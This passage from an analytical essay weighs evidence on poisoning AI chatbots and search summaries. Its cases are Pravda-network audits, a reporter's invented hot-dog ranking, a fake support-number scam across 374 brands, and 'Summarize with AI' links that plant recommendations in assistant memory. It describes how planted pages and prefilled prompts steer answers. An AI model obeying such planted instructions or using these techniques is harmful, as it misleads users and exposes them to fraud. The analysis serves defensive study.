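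The effective sample is also smaller than 416 answers, because three of the four chatbots nearly always responded to a repeated prompt in the same way. The result therefore depends heavily on which 13 prompts the researchers chose.

### Whether a gap in coverage rules out an attack

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce links to Pravda across all kinds of prompts. Because they found links only for narrow prompts, they conclude that data voids are the better explanation. This reasoning is somewhat convincing for training data, which is what they mainly mean by grooming, but much weaker for retrieval. A planted page has its best chance of reaching the top-k when few genuine pages compete with it, so a flooded retrieval memory should also produce links only for narrow prompts.

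Data voids and the volume of articles can therefore both be causes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that false stories exploit data voids after spreading widely through fringe outlets. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, likewise finds no contradiction between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues can't exclude a campaign aimed at particular voids, but they think it unlikely, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They are probably right that nobody picks out the voids one by one, but at 3.6 million articles a year, some will land in voids even if the operators don't know where the voids are.

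Neither audit shows how much the Pravda network increases chatbots' repetition of false claims, because neither compares the network's claims with similar false claims it had not spread. The nearest thing to a baseline is an earlier NewsGuard audit from July 2024, in which chatbots repeated stories by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, 32 per cent of the time. That is almost the same rate, so it gives no sign that the network had an effect. But the network also spread some of Dougan's stories, which makes the comparison less reliable.

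The network also copies its claims from other sites, so a chatbot may have found the same false claim on the original site. At least 95 of the 151 false answers NewsGuard found contained no link to Pravda. The cause is clearer in a few cases, such as when one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. That was two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have learned about the article in training.

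Claims from the Pravda network can also reach assistants indirectly, through pages that cite its sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes such citations in Wikipedia pages and user-written notes on X. A defence that ranks sources by reputation might block a Pravda site but let the same claim through on a page it ranks highly.

Finally, neither audit shows how often people ask such questions, which would matter to users. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on real conversations.

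### One page about an invented contest

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried to control the answer to a question he had chosen. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put him first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

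Germain had no access to the retriever or the model, and he needed to know little more than the subject of the question. He gave his article a title close to what a user would type, a technique similar to that of laboratory attacks that copy the question into the planted text.

This is the best real-world evidence that a planted page can cause a false answer through retrieval. The contest didn't exist, so no other source could have supplied the ranking beforehand, and 24 hours is too short for the companies to have trained new models on the page. Germain also invented a group of traffic officers known for hula-hooping. During the interview, the presenter searched for the officers, and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, described two of them as real.

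The test was also about as easy as possible, because Germain's page had almost nothing to compete with. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data on searches for the topic show a flat line, so there was little interest in the subject. A false closing time for the Elm Street library would have to compete with the council's own page. Two successes also don't establish a success rate, which would require testing many invented subjects and counting the failures.

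In the one known failure, Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article about a later contest in Paris that she had supposedly won, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this mainly to the other pages that by then supported his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article debunking a false claim can help search tools find that claim, at least when the model omits the correction. The failure fits *PoisonArena*'s results for rival attackers, though one case is weak evidence.

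Commercial versions have to overcome real competition. Germain cites an unnamed study in which about 44 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. The figure measures citations, not how often the answer followed the company's ranking. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (October 2026) described a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. That is harder than winning an imaginary contest, but one example can't show how often it works.

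### False support numbers for hundreds of companies

Criminals can anticipate some questions without any research, because customers of every airline and bank ask for the support number. In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reported on a campaign that plants false phone numbers where search tools and chatbots will find them. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that overcharges them. Globes says people can also be led to the scam when they search for a branch's opening hours, a query very similar to the question about the library.

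The campaign, which the security firm Vigilance Security calls Dark Sourcery, targets 374 brands. The attackers spread the numbers through posts, documents and reviews, some on the websites of universities and public bodies. This is question-targeted poisoning repeated for each brand, because the attackers know what customers will ask and need only change the company's name.

This case could be more informative than the hot dog test about attacks on well-covered subjects, because the companies publish their real numbers. But 374 is the number of brands under attack. It doesn't show for how many of them a chatbot gave a false number, or what share of questions got a false answer. According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the count comes from the firm's own research and the campaign's full extent is unknown.

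Google told the researchers that its bug bounty programme did not cover reports of misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a reason to ask the same question many times and report how often the attack works. An attack that works once in 20 attempts could reach many airline customers, even if an engineer who tries it twice sees nothing wrong.

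### Recommendations saved in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to get into a personal assistant's memory instead of its search results. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

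The company usually targets a whole topic, for example by trying to become the preferred source on finance or event planning. It doesn't need the retriever's parameters, and free tools generate the links. This attack needs a single click, while the social media attack in *MEMORY Wins All* required the user to install an add-on.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The count doesn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how many later recommendations changed. It probably also misses many prompts, because most such buttons would be on web pages that never appear in an email.

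Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The company has a reason to stress its protections, because its own assistant, Copilot, is among the targets. It also sells the security software it recommends for finding the links.

Cause and effect would be easier to establish here than on the open web, because users of many assistants can view and delete saved memories. A researcher could ask for a recommendation with the planted entry in place and again after deleting it, repeating the question enough times in each case to allow for random variation. Microsoft reports no such comparison.

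The route also complicates defences based on provenance. The planted instruction reaches the assistant through the user's input box, so a system like Aegis might label it as the user's own words. To avoid that, the system would have to record whether the user typed the text or a link filled it in.
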